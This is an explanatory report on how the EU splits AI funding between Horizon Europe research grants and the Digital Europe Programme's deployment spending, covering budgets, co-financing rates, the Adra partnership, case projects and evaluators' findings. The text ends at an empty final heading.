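# How Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme divide EU funding for AI research and deployment

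## What each programme is meant to fund

The European Union (EU) pays for artificial intelligence (AI) through two main programmes in its 2021 to 2027 budget. Horizon Europe, the research and innovation programme, supports universities, institutes and companies that develop new technology. The Digital Europe Programme, or Digital Europe, supports deployment. It pays for supercomputers, shared data, test sites and specialist training, and helps small firms and public offices use technology that already works. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has overall charge of both programmes. It spends the money mostly through grants, which support projects that applicants propose, and procurement, in which a public body specifies and buys a service or machine.

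### Why the EU added a deployment programme

Horizon Europe is the latest in a line of research programmes that goes back to the 1980s, while Digital Europe is new. According to the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), the EU had no programme specifically for digital deployment before 2021, which left a gap in investment at the stage where businesses and administrations would have to take up new technology. The EU did support some deployment through ISA², a scheme that helped public administrations make their computer systems work together, which the law that created Digital Europe closed. But the EU had no large programme that covered the main digital technologies at once.

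The case for the Digital Europe Programme rested on comparisons with the United States and China. None of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2021 was EU-funded. *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Commission, also cites figures from the 2018 impact assessment. EU funding for high-performance computing was 60% of the American level, and only 20% of small and medium-sized firms were highly digitised, compared with 58% of large ones. More research would not obviously have closed the gap between smaller and large firms, since the large firms were already using the technology.

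Digital Europe now has six objectives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/694* (2021) set the first five, and the Chips Act added a sixth, semiconductors, in 2023. The table compares the regulation's original allocations with the commitments that Simmonds and colleagues counted up to the end of 2024.

| Objective | Allocation in 2021 (€ million) | Committed by end of 2024 (€ million) | Connection with AI |
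|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 2,227 | 598 | Supercomputers for training models |
| AI, with cloud and data | 2,062 | 598 | Data, algorithms, test sites |
| Cybersecurity | 1,650 | 526 | Mostly indirect |
| Advanced digital skills | 577 | 215 | Degrees and short courses in AI |
| Adoption and best use of digital technology | 1,072 | 737 | Advice for firms and public bodies |
| Semiconductors | none | 264 | Chip design and pilot production |

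The second objective funds most of the AI work. It pays for data resources and algorithm libraries that businesses, universities and administrations can use, a network of testing facilities, and help in bringing AI products to market. The first objective also supports AI by funding computing equipment in the AI Factories, centres that give companies and researchers access to an EU-funded supercomputer. The fifth funds European Digital Innovation Hubs, where firms can try a technology before investing in it.

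By the end of 2024, Digital Europe's AI objective had 73 projects worth €598 million, or 29% of its 2021 allocation, while the programme as a whole had committed 37% of its budget. These figures come from Simmonds and colleagues, whose description of the AI objective as substantially ahead of plan therefore seems generous. The comparison is rough because legislators changed the allocations to make room for semiconductors. For example, a Croatian ministry's page, *Digital Europe Programme*, lists €2.0 billion for supercomputing under the six-objective version, down from €2.2 billion.

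### Where the law draws the line

Horizon Europe has its own law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021). Its annex on how the two programmes fit together matches the one in the Digital Europe regulation almost point for point. Under both annexes, the programmes will cover the same subjects, including AI, but are supposed to differ in the kind of activity they fund and its intended results.

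Horizon Europe may fund only research and innovation, which includes developing, testing, demonstrating and piloting technology. Digital Europe builds capacity, such as computing centres and data spaces (arrangements for sharing data within a sector). It also spreads existing or tested technology in areas of public interest, such as health, justice and education, and in markets that fail to supply what is needed. The standard example of such a market failure is the digitisation of small firms.

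For example, Horizon Europe is meant to fund a university team to invent a better method of finding tumours in scans and run the first trials. Digital Europe would cover a permanent site where many companies can test such tools under hospital conditions, as well as help for hospitals that want to adopt them.

Digital Europe is meant to progressively take up and deploy digital technologies as they mature under Horizon Europe, but this transfer has no deadline or reserved budget. Digital Europe also opens its infrastructure to researchers for tests and experiments in Horizon Europe projects. The annexes call for strong coordination between the programmes but give no Horizon Europe project a right to follow-up money.

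This arrangement rests on the European Union's judgement, stated in the preamble to the Digital Europe regulation, that supercomputing, cybersecurity and AI were "sufficiently mature to move beyond the research phase". That was reasonable for supercomputers, which a public authority can order from a supplier. It was only partly true of AI in April 2021, and generative AI has since made it harder to treat the whole field as equally mature. For that reason, the Commission's last work programmes for Digital Europe, which set out its calls and budgets for 2025 to 2027, include new activities on generative AI.

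The legal division between the programmes is also less strict than the words "research" and "deployment" suggest. Both can fund testing. Horizon Europe can also support "pre-commercial deployment" of digital technology, and its innovation actions, the type of project closest to the market, can include large-scale product validation and market replication. Digital Europe can fund the development of commercial AI applications as well as their spread.

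The selection criteria separate the programmes more clearly. Evaluators score Horizon Europe proposals on excellence, impact and quality of implementation. For Digital Europe, they consider the project's maturity, the soundness of its implementation plan, and whether it faces a financial obstacle such as a lack of market finance. A strong idea with no plan for running a service could score well in Horizon Europe but would probably be rejected by Digital Europe.

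### Technology readiness levels

Officials often express the same division in technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale that NASA devised and the EU has adapted. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 3 they have experimental proof that a concept works, and at level 4 they have validated the technology in a laboratory. At level 5 they have validated it in a relevant environment, meaning conditions close to those of real use, and at level 6 they have demonstrated it there. At level 7 a prototype of the whole system runs in its operational setting. At level 8 the system is complete and qualified, and at level 9 it has been proven in operation.

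Simmonds and colleagues place Horizon Europe at technology readiness levels 4 to 8 and Digital Europe at levels 8 to 9. The two ranges overlap at level 8, where developers still have to show that a finished system works for ordinary users. Applicants with a project at that level could plausibly apply to either programme, and the choice would have to depend on the type of activity.

The upper end of the evaluators' range agrees reasonably well with the law, but the lower end does not. The Horizon Europe regulation defines a research and innovation action, the programme's standard research project, as one that may include basic research. It also covers tests on a small-scale prototype in a laboratory or simulated environment, which seems to correspond to TRL 4 or 5. Much of what legally counts as a research action therefore falls below the evaluators' range. The regulation also requires the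 collaborative parts of the programme to balance lower and higher TRLs across "the whole value chain", and sets aside €15.0 billion for the European Research Council, which funds frontier research that individual scientists propose.

Levels 4 to 8 are best understood as the part of Horizon Europe that matters for a handover to Digital Europe. They leave out the programme's early research, which matters for AI because Horizon Europe can fund a new training method or a theoretical result even if it leads to no product for years.

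### Budgets and managers

Horizon Europe is about ten times as large as Digital Europe. Its main budget for 2021 to 2027 is €86.1 billion, and a separate adjustment adds €3 billion in 2018 prices. Digital Europe has €8.16 billion, up from €7.59 billion in the original regulation. The European Commission calls this budget "relatively modest" for the programme's goals.

Most of Horizon Europe has little to do with computers, so comparing the two programmes' total budgets exaggerates the imbalance. The Commission estimates the digital share of Horizon Europe at about €33 billion, which is four times Digital Europe's whole budget. Horizon Europe's "Digital, Industry and Space" section has €13.5 billion, so even if all of that counted as digital, more than half of the €33 billion would have to come from other areas, such as health, energy or basic science.

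The two programmes' funding for AI alone cannot be compared directly. Digital Europe has an AI objective with its own allocation, but Horizon Europe has no budget line for AI, which shares the Digital, Industry and Space money with robotics, big data, high-performance computing and other fields. The 2021 allocation of €2.06 billion to Digital Europe's AI objective is also an imprecise measure of AI funding, since it includes data and cloud projects and leaves out the supercomputers.

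Horizon Europe funds mainly through grants. Digital Europe was supposed to rely primarily on procurement, but in practice it has relied on grants as well. Of the €3.02 billion it had committed by the end of 2024, Simmonds and colleagues attribute €1.75 billion to grants and €721 million to procurement, with the rest going through financial instruments and agreements with other bodies. Grants make up a larger share under the AI objective, with 56 grants worth €462 million and 17 procurements worth €136 million. Applicants for AI funding will therefore usually be applying for grants in both programmes, but on very different terms.

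The Commission directly manages Digital Europe's objectives on AI, skills and adoption, mainly through its digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). The European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) handles about 20% of the Digital Europe budget and also manages Horizon Europe calls. A dedicated European centre runs most of Digital Europe's cybersecurity objective.

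The EU instead funds supercomputing and semiconductors through joint undertakings, bodies in which it pools money with national governments and private partners. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers, and the Chips Joint Undertaking runs the semiconductor programme. Both draw on Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, so each can plan research and purchases together. AI has no equivalent body outside the supercomputing centres. Adra, an association of companies and researchers, advises the Commission on Horizon Europe's AI calls but does not hold either programme's budget.

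### What a grant pays

In practice, the programmes differ most in the share of a project's cost that the EU covers. The participant must cover the rest, known as co-financing, with money from its own funds, a national ministry or a private partner.

In a Horizon Europe research action, the EU may reimburse up to 100% of eligible costs. These include direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, plus a flat 25% of direct costs for overheads such as buildings and administration. Digital Europe's standard instrument is the simple grant, which accounts for 41% of the programme's EU contribution. This grant pays 50% of eligible costs and allows a flat 7% for overheads. A university with €1 million of direct costs and no subcontractors could therefore receive up to €1.25 million for a Horizon Europe research action, compared with €535,000 from a Digital Europe simple grant.

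| | Horizon Europe research action | Digital Europe simple grant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Overhead allowance | €250,000 | €70,000 |
| Total eligible costs | €1,250,000 | €1,070,000 |
| EU funding rate | 100% | 50% |
| EU grant | €1,250,000 | €535,000 |
| Eligible costs left to the university | €0 | €535,000 |

For the same work, the Horizon Europe grant is 2.3 times as large as the Digital Europe grant. The Digital Europe grant does not cover the university's direct costs, leaving it to find €465,000 for those alone. If its actual overheads, such as lighting and accounting, come to 25% of direct costs, the total shortfall is €715,000.

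A company loses less funding when it moves from Horizon Europe to Digital Europe. In a Horizon Europe innovation action, the maximum rate for a profit-making firm is 70%, so the same direct costs would bring it €875,000. It would receive €340,000 less from a Digital Europe simple grant. Non-profit bodies can receive up to 100% even in innovation actions, so a university loses the full €715,000 whenever it moves to a simple grant to deploy its own technology.

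The European Commission chooses the 50% rate in its work programmes. The European Union allows Digital Europe grants to cover up to 100% of eligible costs, subject to the general principle of co-financing. The Commission defends the lower rate as a way to draw national, regional and private money into projects close to the market, but universities, public administrations and small firms have found it hard to cover the other half.

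The Commission reports a success rate of about 49% for Digital Europe grants, with a lot of variation between topics, compared with 12.9 to 15% for Horizon Europe overall. It attributes the gap to the small number of organisations or consortia that can hope to qualify, because a project needs the right expertise, capacity and co-funding. If that is right, much of the selection happens before anyone submits a proposal, and the 49% does not indicate the chances of an organisation that cannot raise its half of the funding.

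Simmonds and colleagues found that the coordinator of a Digital Europe application spends 3.1 to 3.9 person-months on it, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for Horizon Europe. But Digital Europe applications succeed more often. Dividing by the success rates gives roughly 6 to 8 person-months of coordinators' work for each Digital Europe grant won, and 12 to 17 for each Horizon Europe grant. For an organisation that already has its co-financing in place, a Digital Europe grant therefore takes less work to win.

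## How research priorities are set and results passed on to deployment

Horizon Europe's AI calls come partly from the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership, a standing agreement between the Commission and an outside association, Adra (the AI, Data and Robotics Association). Five organisations founded Adra in May 2021, according to Ufuk Avrupa, a Turkish website on Horizon Europe. Of the five, BDVA represents companies and institutes that work with large amounts of data, and euRobotics represents those that work on robotics. CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI are mainly networks of academic AI researchers.

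### What the Commission and Adra agreed

The partnership began in June 2021 and runs to the end of 2030. Under Adra and the European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership*, the Commission plans to spend up to €1.3 billion of Horizon Europe money on calls in the partnership's field. Adra's members also plan to contribute up to €1.3 billion, which should "at least match" the EU's contribution. If the Commission spends the full sum, members would have to contribute their maximum to match it. Nobody can enforce either figure, because the memorandum has no legal force.

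Members contribute in kind and do not pay into a common fund. Their contribution includes EU project costs that the grant does not cover and "additional activities" they fund themselves, such as training, work on technical standards and bringing research results to market. Spending on factories or distribution does not count towards the €1.3 billion. If members fall well short, the partnership's board can recommend that the Commission reduce its own spending to match, which would also hurt researchers who had no part in the shortfall.

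The Commission and a representative of Adra's side co-chair this board. Adra proposes research priorities and call topics, and the Commission has committed to consult it while drafting each work programme and to take its advice into account. The draft then goes to a committee of national representatives. Adra can therefore influence topics, but it cannot adopt them or choose which projects win funding in the open calls.

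Adra's members can apply for grants on which Adra has advised. A company that takes part in the discussions could learn early what a call will ask for, or steer the call towards its own strengths. The memorandum provides for open membership and publication of the board's decisions, but the board can decide whether to adopt rules on conflicts of interest. The Commission has since reduced the advantage of early knowledge by publishing draft work programmes, as it reports in its *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026).

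### An agenda wider than its funding

Adra's plans go well beyond research. *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2023), which covers Horizon Europe's last three years, includes deployment in its title. The 2021 memorandum lists faster uptake by industry as its first operational objective and excellent research as its second. The partners also aim to raise the share of projects that run experiments close to the market from at least 10% after two years to about 40% after eight.

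However, the partnership can spend its EU money only on research and innovation. Members must pay for later stages themselves or find other funding. The memorandum commits the partners only to exploring other EU programmes and gives Adra no formal role in Digital Europe's calls. Adra can therefore plan the whole route from laboratory to market, but its formal advice on EU funding covers only research and innovation.

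Some of the partnership's projects come close to the market. *Support to partnership projects* (Villar, Linden and Piatkiewicz, 2025) lists the projects that the partnership introduced at an event in February 2024. Of the 55 entries, 34 are research and innovation actions, 20 are innovation actions, which involve more testing and demonstration, and one is a coordination project. They fall under 14 topics, ranging from language technology to robots for industry.

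Few projects of this kind reach the last stages of development. ERA-LEARN, an information service on European research partnerships, reports that technology readiness levels 5 to 7 account for 86% of funding in partnerships of this type, and levels 8 and 9 for 10%. These figures, which cover other fields as well as AI, suggest that most projects stop before the levels at which Digital Europe operates, so someone would have to pay for the work in between.

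### What the partnership has delivered

By the end of 2023, the AI partnership had committed €606.5 million of Horizon Europe money, 47% of its upper limit, according to the European Commission's April 2025 interim evaluation of Horizon Europe. That amount made it the largest of the eleven co-programmed partnerships, which are based on a memorandum rather than a separate legal body.

The partners had contributed much less. Participants had put €54.0 million of their own money into EU projects, and members had reported €144.6 million in additional activities. Together these sums come to 15% of the planned €1.3 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the €54.0 million covers all participants, while only contributions from Adra's members and their affiliates count under the memorandum.

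The partners had added €0.33 for each euro of EU money. Across all co-programmed partnerships the figure was €3.36, and the partnership with the next lowest figure reached €2.40. The figure for AI leaves out additional activities in 2023, but the manufacturing partnership has the same gap in its data and still reached €6.04. To match the EU's spending by the end of 2023, Adra's members would have needed to report almost four times as much in additional activities as they did.

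The members still have until 2030 to catch up. The comparison with other partnerships is also less reliable than it looks, because nobody certifies the additional activities, which members report in confidence. The European Commission does not know whether several members have declared the same work, or whether other EU funds have paid for some of it. Other partnerships may have overstated their contributions, and Adra may have recorded its own poorly. Adra was also slow to get started as an organisation. Villar and colleagues explain that it was going to lead the work of connecting the partnership's projects, but the technology company Atos took over because Adra did not yet have a secretary general.

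There is less evidence on whether Adra's advice has improved the choice of research topics. The European Commission (2024) called the partnership "instrumental" in structuring EU support for AI research, but the Commission co-chairs it. The consultancy Technopolis Group led an evaluation of eleven partnerships, including this one. It found that partnerships in general built trust and lowered investment risks, but warned that they needed to fit better with the rest of Horizon Europe to avoid working in silos. ERA-LEARN's *Interim Evaluation of Horizon Europe* recommends that partnerships publish full lists of their members, which would help outsiders judge Adra by checking whether its members contribute what they promised.

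Adra also advises on only part of the EU's AI research. In 2021 and 2022 alone, the European Commission allocated more than €3 billion to AI research and innovation, about five times what the partnership had committed by the end of 2023.

More recent figures combine all the co-programmed partnerships. Their Horizon Europe funding rose from €3.1 billion at the end of 2023 to €4.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to ERA-LEARN's *European Commission publishes Annual Report on RTD Activities*. If the AI partnership kept its share of about 19%, it had committed roughly €830 million. That would be less than the €1.3 billion that ERA-LEARN (2026) still lists as the EU's commitment, with two years of calls remaining.

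### How the Commission connects calls

The European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, works on AI in both programmes and has a unit for coordinating research with deployment. Its staff can therefore plan a research topic in one work programme and a deployment topic on the same subject in the other. The Commission describes this kind of cooperation in security research, where officials from the two programmes have designed calls and evaluated proposals together.

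Paired Horizon Europe and Digital Europe projects can share data, standards and test users while both are running, but new results from the research project will come too late for a Digital Europe call. The Commission adopted Horizon Europe's work programme for 2026 and 2027 in December 2025, and Digital Europe's last calls also fall in 2027. A research project usually takes three or four years, so one that wins a grant in 2026 will finish around 2030. Deploying those results will require money from whatever programme follows.

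Some links connect one research call with another. For example, applicants to the 2026 robotics topic HORIZON-CL4-2026-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-08 are asked to build on euRobin, a network of robotics centres that won its grant under a 2021 topic. Ideal-ist, a network of advisers on EU digital funding, also links this topic to HORIZON-CL4-2026-05-DIGITAL-EMERGING-03, on robotics platforms for industry and services. The second topic is labelled "Apply AI", after the Commission's strategy for getting more organisations to use AI, but it funds a research and innovation action under Horizon Europe. Even a call intended to support deployment can therefore fund research.

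The Commission also writes conditions into calls. CORDIS, its research database, lists a 2024 robotics topic (HORIZON-CL4-2024-DIGITAL-EMERGING-01-04) whose projects are told to share results through the AI-on-Demand Platform, a similar platform for robotics, or both. According to CORDIS, projects under a 2027 topic (HORIZON-CL4-2027-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-05) should make full use of the robotics resources already on the AI-on-Demand Platform and avoid duplicating them. Such conditions can get a result published and perhaps reused by the next research team, but a company that wants to use it still needs someone to maintain the software and answer questions, often after the original grant has ended.

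Digital Europe can also reward applicants for synergy, meaning that projects in two programmes build on or complement each other. Its regulation includes synergy among the award criteria, but only "where applicable" and with no fixed number of points. LIFE, the EU's environment programme, offers a stronger incentive by giving bonus points to standard proposals that substantially build on the results of other EU programmes. The European Commission counted 184 projects that earned this bonus in the 2021 to 2023 calls, mainly for building on EU research.

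Joint undertakings, which can draw on both budgets, link the two programmes most closely. The table compares the two digital joint undertakings with the AI partnership, using European Commission figures for the end of 2023, in millions of euros.

| | AI, Data and Robotics Partnership | EuroHPC (supercomputing) | Chips Joint Undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | 606.5 | 45.9 | 349.5 |
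| Other EU programmes | 0 | 187.1 | 0 |
| Participants' own money in projects | 54.0 | 223.0 | 878.3 |
| Additional activities | 144.6 (2021 and 2022 only) | 0 | 0 |
| Added by partners per euro of EU money | €0.33 | €0.96 | €2.51 |

EuroHPC was already combining money from both programmes at that point, with Digital Europe as its main source. The Chips Joint Undertaking had not yet awarded any Digital Europe funds. Both joint undertakings attracted more money per EU euro than the AI partnership did, but the ratios do not measure private investment, because national governments are members of both undertakings and supply part of the money.

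### The AI-on-Demand Platform

The AI-on-Demand Platform is a website where developers can find AI models, data sets and software tools. AI4EU, a project of about 80 partners, built the first version and a community of researchers around it. The project started in 2019 with €20 million from Horizon 2020, the research programme before Horizon Europe.

AI4Europe then continued the work under Horizon Europe. Villar and colleagues recount that in October 2022 a team from University College Cork presented the project and the platform to the partnership's first group of new research projects, which would supply much of the platform's future content. Each of these projects had two minutes to present itself by video, and the audience also heard about Digital Europe's innovation hubs.

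Two more projects moved the platform into Digital Europe. PrePAI did the preparatory work, and DeployAI started building a version for companies and public bodies. The European Commission describes the platform from January 2024 as digital infrastructure that lets users easily deploy AI technologies. By that time, five years after AI4EU started, the platform had depended on four projects under three programmes.

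Research continued after deployment began. AI4Europe and DeployAI both presented their work at the partnership's event in February 2024, and in August 2025 the platform's research website still described its cooperation with Adra as a bridge between research and practical use (AIoD, 2025). This overlap helps the platform, which needs new research results as well as new users. It also leaves two groups of organisations, with different funding rules, responsible for what users see as one service.

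### Cancer imaging

Developers need large numbers of labelled scans to train AI that can find tumours, but hospitals hold these scans separately and have to protect patients' privacy. Horizon 2020 funded five projects to work on this problem, known as the AI for Health Imaging projects: CHAIMELEON, EuCanImage, INCISIVE, PRIMAGE and ProCAncer-I. Each gathered its own images and developed its own tools. ProCAncer-I, for example, worked on prostate cancer and PRIMAGE on childhood cancers.

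By the end of this stage, several valuable collections existed, but a developer who wanted to use all of them had to deal with different formats and access rules. EUCAIM, the European Federation for Cancer Images, began in January 2023 under Digital Europe to connect the collections. It is developing a common catalogue, shared technical standards and a single procedure for requesting access. Hospitals can keep their scans on their own computers, and researchers can run an algorithm there without copying the images to a central store.

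Of the three cases, this one comes closest to the sequence the law describes. Research teams worked out how to collect and label the images, and a deployment project turned the results into shared infrastructure. But EUCAIM mainly helps people who develop and test AI, many of them researchers. A hospital that wants to use a finished product for diagnosis still has to buy it, connect it to its systems and train its staff.

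EUCAIM and the AI-on-Demand Platform both grew out of Horizon 2020 projects. They show that Digital Europe can take over results from earlier EU research, but are weaker evidence that results can pass from Horizon Europe to Digital Europe within one seven-year budget.

### AI Factories

The AI Factories combine the two programmes differently. EuroHPC chooses sites from proposals by national governments and supercomputing centres. It selected the first seven in December 2024 and had selected 19 by October 2025. Digital Europe provides the EU's share of the cost of a new or upgraded supercomputer, and Horizon Europe helps pay for setting up and operating the factory around it. Participating countries also contribute. The factory's staff help users prepare data, train models and learn to use the machine.

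Digital Europe buys the supercomputer used to train experimental models, while Horizon Europe supports the help desk for small firms. A simple split between research and deployment would probably reverse this, because the supercomputer is research equipment and the help desk looks like deployment. But the purchase fits Digital Europe's task of building capacity, and Horizon Europe can support the help desk as help for innovation, since many of its users are developing new AI. Horizon Europe's much larger budget was probably another reason to use it.

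Technology readiness levels do not resolve the question either. A start-up may use the supercomputer, a proven product, to train a model that is only an early experiment. On the same day, the machine can serve both a university group testing a new training method and a company adapting an existing model for its customers.

Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme fund the same centre at the same time, and EuroHPC manages the EU's contribution from each. A result therefore does not have to pass from one programme to the other, which avoids the wait between a research grant and a deployment call. However, the centre now depends on both budgets, because small firms would find the supercomputer hard to use without support staff, who could do little without the machine.

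## What evaluators found, and the proposed remedy

In December 2025 the European Commission published its interim evaluation of Digital Europe, which covers the programme from November 2021 to the end of 2024. The evaluation drew heavily on a study by Simmonds and colleagues at the consultancies Technopolis and Ramboll, who carried out more than 100 interviews, five surveys with 1,756 participants, a public consultation and three case studies. They judged the programme fit for purpose, although stakeholders told them it was too small to make much difference to the EU economy as a whole.

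The evaluation came too early to show whether Digital Europe had made firms more productive. The first project began only in mid-2022, and few had finished by the cut-off date. Evaluators could count what projects had built, but they knew little about who used it, because grant recipients were not required to track users. The European Commission counts 55,100 companies and 25,800 public organisations as users. Most of the companies came through the European Digital Innovation Hubs. According to Simmonds and colleagues, the hubs had reached over 50,000 users, and over 15,000 of them had received a concrete service.

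DG CNECT, which runs much of the programme, also prepared the Commission's evaluation of it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body, advised DG CNECT not to rely on forecasts from an economic model, because an evaluation should rest on observed results.

### The same organisations in both programmes

Of the 3,474 organisations in the Digital Europe data, 1,601 also took part in Horizon Europe. The table shows the overlap that Simmonds and colleagues found under each objective except semiconductors, for which they had no figures.

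| Digital Europe objective | Organisations | Also in Horizon Europe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 107 | 90 | 84% |
| AI, with cloud and data | 643 | 447 | 70% |
| Advanced digital skills | 464 | 279 | 60% |
| Cybersecurity | 582 | 344 | 59% |
| Adoption and best use of digital technology | 2,297 | 987 | 43% |
| All (some organisations appear under several objectives) | 3,474 | 1,601 | 46% |

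The share of participants that also have Horizon Europe projects is lowest for the adoption objective, which funds the innovation hubs and so works most directly with ordinary firms. The share for AI is closer to that for supercomputing, where few organisations have the necessary expertise. Only 196 of the AI objective's 643 participants had no Horizon Europe project.

This overlap could help results reach users, since a team that developed a method is well placed to deploy it. It could also mean that research institutions get deployment money because they know how to apply for EU grants. Small and medium-sized firms received only 17% of Digital Europe's grant funding but made up over 99% of the companies that used its services, so small firms can benefit from a grant that a research institute holds.

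Simmonds and colleagues treat shared participation as a sign that knowledge could pass between the programmes, but warn that it proves little for large universities, which may have many unrelated projects.

### Whether both programmes pay for the same work

An organisation with a grant from each programme receives double funding only if both grants cover the same costs. Neither Simmonds and colleagues nor the Commission identifies a case of double funding in their findings on how Horizon Europe and Digital Europe fit together.

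Stakeholders worried about duplication among Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), sites where developers test AI products in realistic conditions. Digital Europe funds four of them, for health, manufacturing, agriculture and smart cities, and Horizon Europe funds one for energy. Because each serves a different sector, they do not obviously duplicate each other. Poor coordination is a likelier problem, since the energy site belongs to a programme with a different timetable and different conditions.

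The clearest dispute over double funding involves another fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF), which the EU set up after the pandemic. The Commission's evaluation lists 60 Digital Europe grants that also received RRF money, including five for TEFs. In some of these projects, the two funds shared the same costs and together covered up to 100% of them. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, regards this as double funding. The Commission says it allowed the practice only in exceptional cases, and it has since stopped combining the two funds.

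The lack of documented duplication between Horizon Europe and Digital Europe is only weak evidence that it is rare. The Commission has no automated way of tracking links between projects, and the consultants examined projects that looked likely to complement each other, which is a poor way to find duplication. The consultants also acknowledge a "clear overlap zone" at high technology readiness levels. In their view, Horizon Europe covers innovations that are new to the market and Digital Europe covers those that are new to a firm, but the same product can be both.

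### How far deployment builds on research

Simmonds and colleagues report a high level of synergy between the two programmes, but their data supports a more cautious conclusion. In their survey of grant recipients, 41% said their Digital Europe project built directly on other EU-funded work, 34% said it did not, and 25% did not know. The question also covered regional and recovery funds, so the share that built on Horizon Europe work is probably below 41%.

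The consultants also examined 120 pairings, each of which matched a Digital Europe project with one of four other programmes: Horizon Europe, its predecessor Horizon 2020, the education programme Erasmus+ and the Connecting Europe Facility, which funds infrastructure. DG CNECT had chosen the pairings in three steps:

1. It looked for Digital Europe projects that shared a participant with one of the four programmes and mentioned that programme in their proposals.
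2. Software ranked these projects by how relevant their proposals were to the other programme.
3. Officials read the highest-ranked proposals and picked 30 for each programme.

Simmonds and colleagues found clear evidence of an actual or potential synergy in 48 of the 120 pairings, or 40%. Since officials had picked the most promising cases, the rate for Digital Europe as a whole is probably lower. Much of the evidence also came from the proposals, which applicants wrote before starting work, when they had good reason to promise links with other projects.

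The Commission overstated this result. In its own evaluation, it wrote that 40% of 130 projects "indeed created" synergies. The consultants had studied 120 pairings involving 100 projects, and their 40% figure included synergies that might never happen. The most direct evidence comes from the 13 projects that continued the work of an earlier project.

The consultants then surveyed the managers of the 100 projects, and 30 replied. Of those, 27 had described synergies in their proposals, but only 12 had discussed them with the Commission or another authority before the project began. Nine said their projects used results from Horizon 2020. The sample was small and officials had picked the projects for their promise, so the survey reveals little about the rest of the programme.

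Individual cases are more convincing. DEEP, a series of EU research projects, developed software that lets a program run across different parts of a supercomputer. EuroHPC is now deploying it on machines including JUPITER, which Digital Europe helped to buy and which is the EU's first computer to exceed a quintillion calculations per second. CyberSuite, a Digital Europe project, is using tools from more than 15 earlier EU projects to build a marketplace of cybersecurity services for small firms. Its call for proposals required applicants to use past research results, so the Commission can get results reused when it makes reuse a condition of funding. Neither case is mainly about AI, however. The best AI examples remain the AI-on-Demand Platform and the cancer imaging network.

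### Why the handover is slow

Focus group participants told Simmonds and colleagues that much of the difficulty arose because officials plan research and deployment separately, with no strategy for taking a technology from one to the other. One suggestion was to reserve part of the budget for links between programmes.

Grant procedures add to the delay. The Commission aims to sign Digital Europe grants within nine months of a call's deadline, but its evaluation shows that 48% of calls missed this target in 2022 and 26% in 2024. In Horizon Europe's first two years, the average wait was 273 days, or about nine months. A research team that finished its project and immediately found a suitable Digital Europe call could therefore wait most of a year for the next grant, on top of the time spent applying. By then, a competing AI model could have made the team's work obsolete.

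Horizon Europe research has no fast track to deployment under Digital Europe. The European Commission now accepts that one is needed so that companies can bring new research to market without extra paperwork or gaps in funding.

Public purchasing could also help. Simmonds and colleagues point to the United States, where research agencies fund early development and public authorities commit to buying the first working product. A start-up can then invest with some confidence that it will have a customer. European buyers still rely heavily on products already on the market, though EuroHPC has bought quantum processors from Pasqal, a French start-up.

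The consultants recommended joint calls, or phased calls that would take a project from research into deployment. They also proposed vouchers for small firms to use facilities in other countries. A Bulgarian company, for example, could use one to pay for time at an AI Factory abroad.

The Court of Auditors had raised a similar concern in its May 2024 special report on the EU's AI ambitions. It found that the Commission had increased its spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private money, and needed to do more to get the results commercialised. Since then, the EU has launched the AI Factories and the Commission has adopted its Apply AI strategy. But at the end of 2025, the Commission was still planning to create the fast track from research to deployment.

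The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, studied Digital Europe in Germany, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. It found that many potential users had never heard of the programme and that access to information was unequal. It called for better communication and more structured exchanges with employers and unions.

### Finding the other half of the money

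Universities, public bodies and small firms that know the programme well may still be unable to raise their half of a project's costs. The difficulty depends partly on the country. Denmark's national fund, worth about €4 million for 2024 and 2025, pays up to 25% of a project's total costs. A Danish university with a 50% EU grant would still have to find at least another 25%. The Netherlands and Austria also have national schemes, but many countries have none. Organisations in countries with weaker digital sectors may therefore miss out on a programme that could help them catch up.

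For some public-interest work, the source of the half that the EU doesn't cover also matters. Digital Europe funds the European Digital Media Observatory, a network that works against disinformation and monitors whether companies comply with codes of practice and the EU's law on online services. In its evaluation, the Commission warns that relying on large companies for the private share of the budget could compromise the network's neutrality. A higher EU funding rate would reduce this risk, while a national scheme would help only where a government chose to pay.

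However, most stakeholders told Simmonds and colleagues that co-financing made participants more committed to delivering a working service. The Commission is considering a 75% funding rate, particularly for small firms. Some Digital Europe grants already offer this rate. For a small firm with €1 million of direct costs, it would raise the grant from €535,000 to €802,500.

### The European Competitiveness Fund

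In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for the 2028 to 2034 budget. The fund would absorb Digital Europe and 13 other funding instruments and divide its spending into four "policy windows". One of these, Digital Leadership, would cover digital technology from research to large-scale deployment. Horizon Europe would remain a separate programme with a structure closely linked to the fund.

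The European Commission presents the fund as an answer to several of the evaluation's criticisms, although it proposed the fund five months before publishing the evaluation. Applicants would follow a single set of rules, and a project with money from another EU programme could also receive support from the fund. The Commission also wants to use more loans and equity investment to attract private capital.

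A single rulebook would probably make it easier to combine grants, and joint planning could provide the strategy that the focus groups wanted. However, the boundary between research and deployment would remain, because Horizon Europe would keep its own budget. If the digital window also supports research, applicants might have to choose between two EU sources of money for similar projects.

The proposal may do less about co-financing. The Commission's December 2025 account of the fund describes simpler rules but gives no new funding rate. Loans would not solve the problem for a university or public office that earns no income from the service it provides.

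The Commission wants the new fund to adapt to emerging priorities. This flexibility would let it respond faster to advances in AI, but could also make it easier to move money away from AI, which shares a dedicated allocation in Digital Europe.

### Negotiations in late 2026

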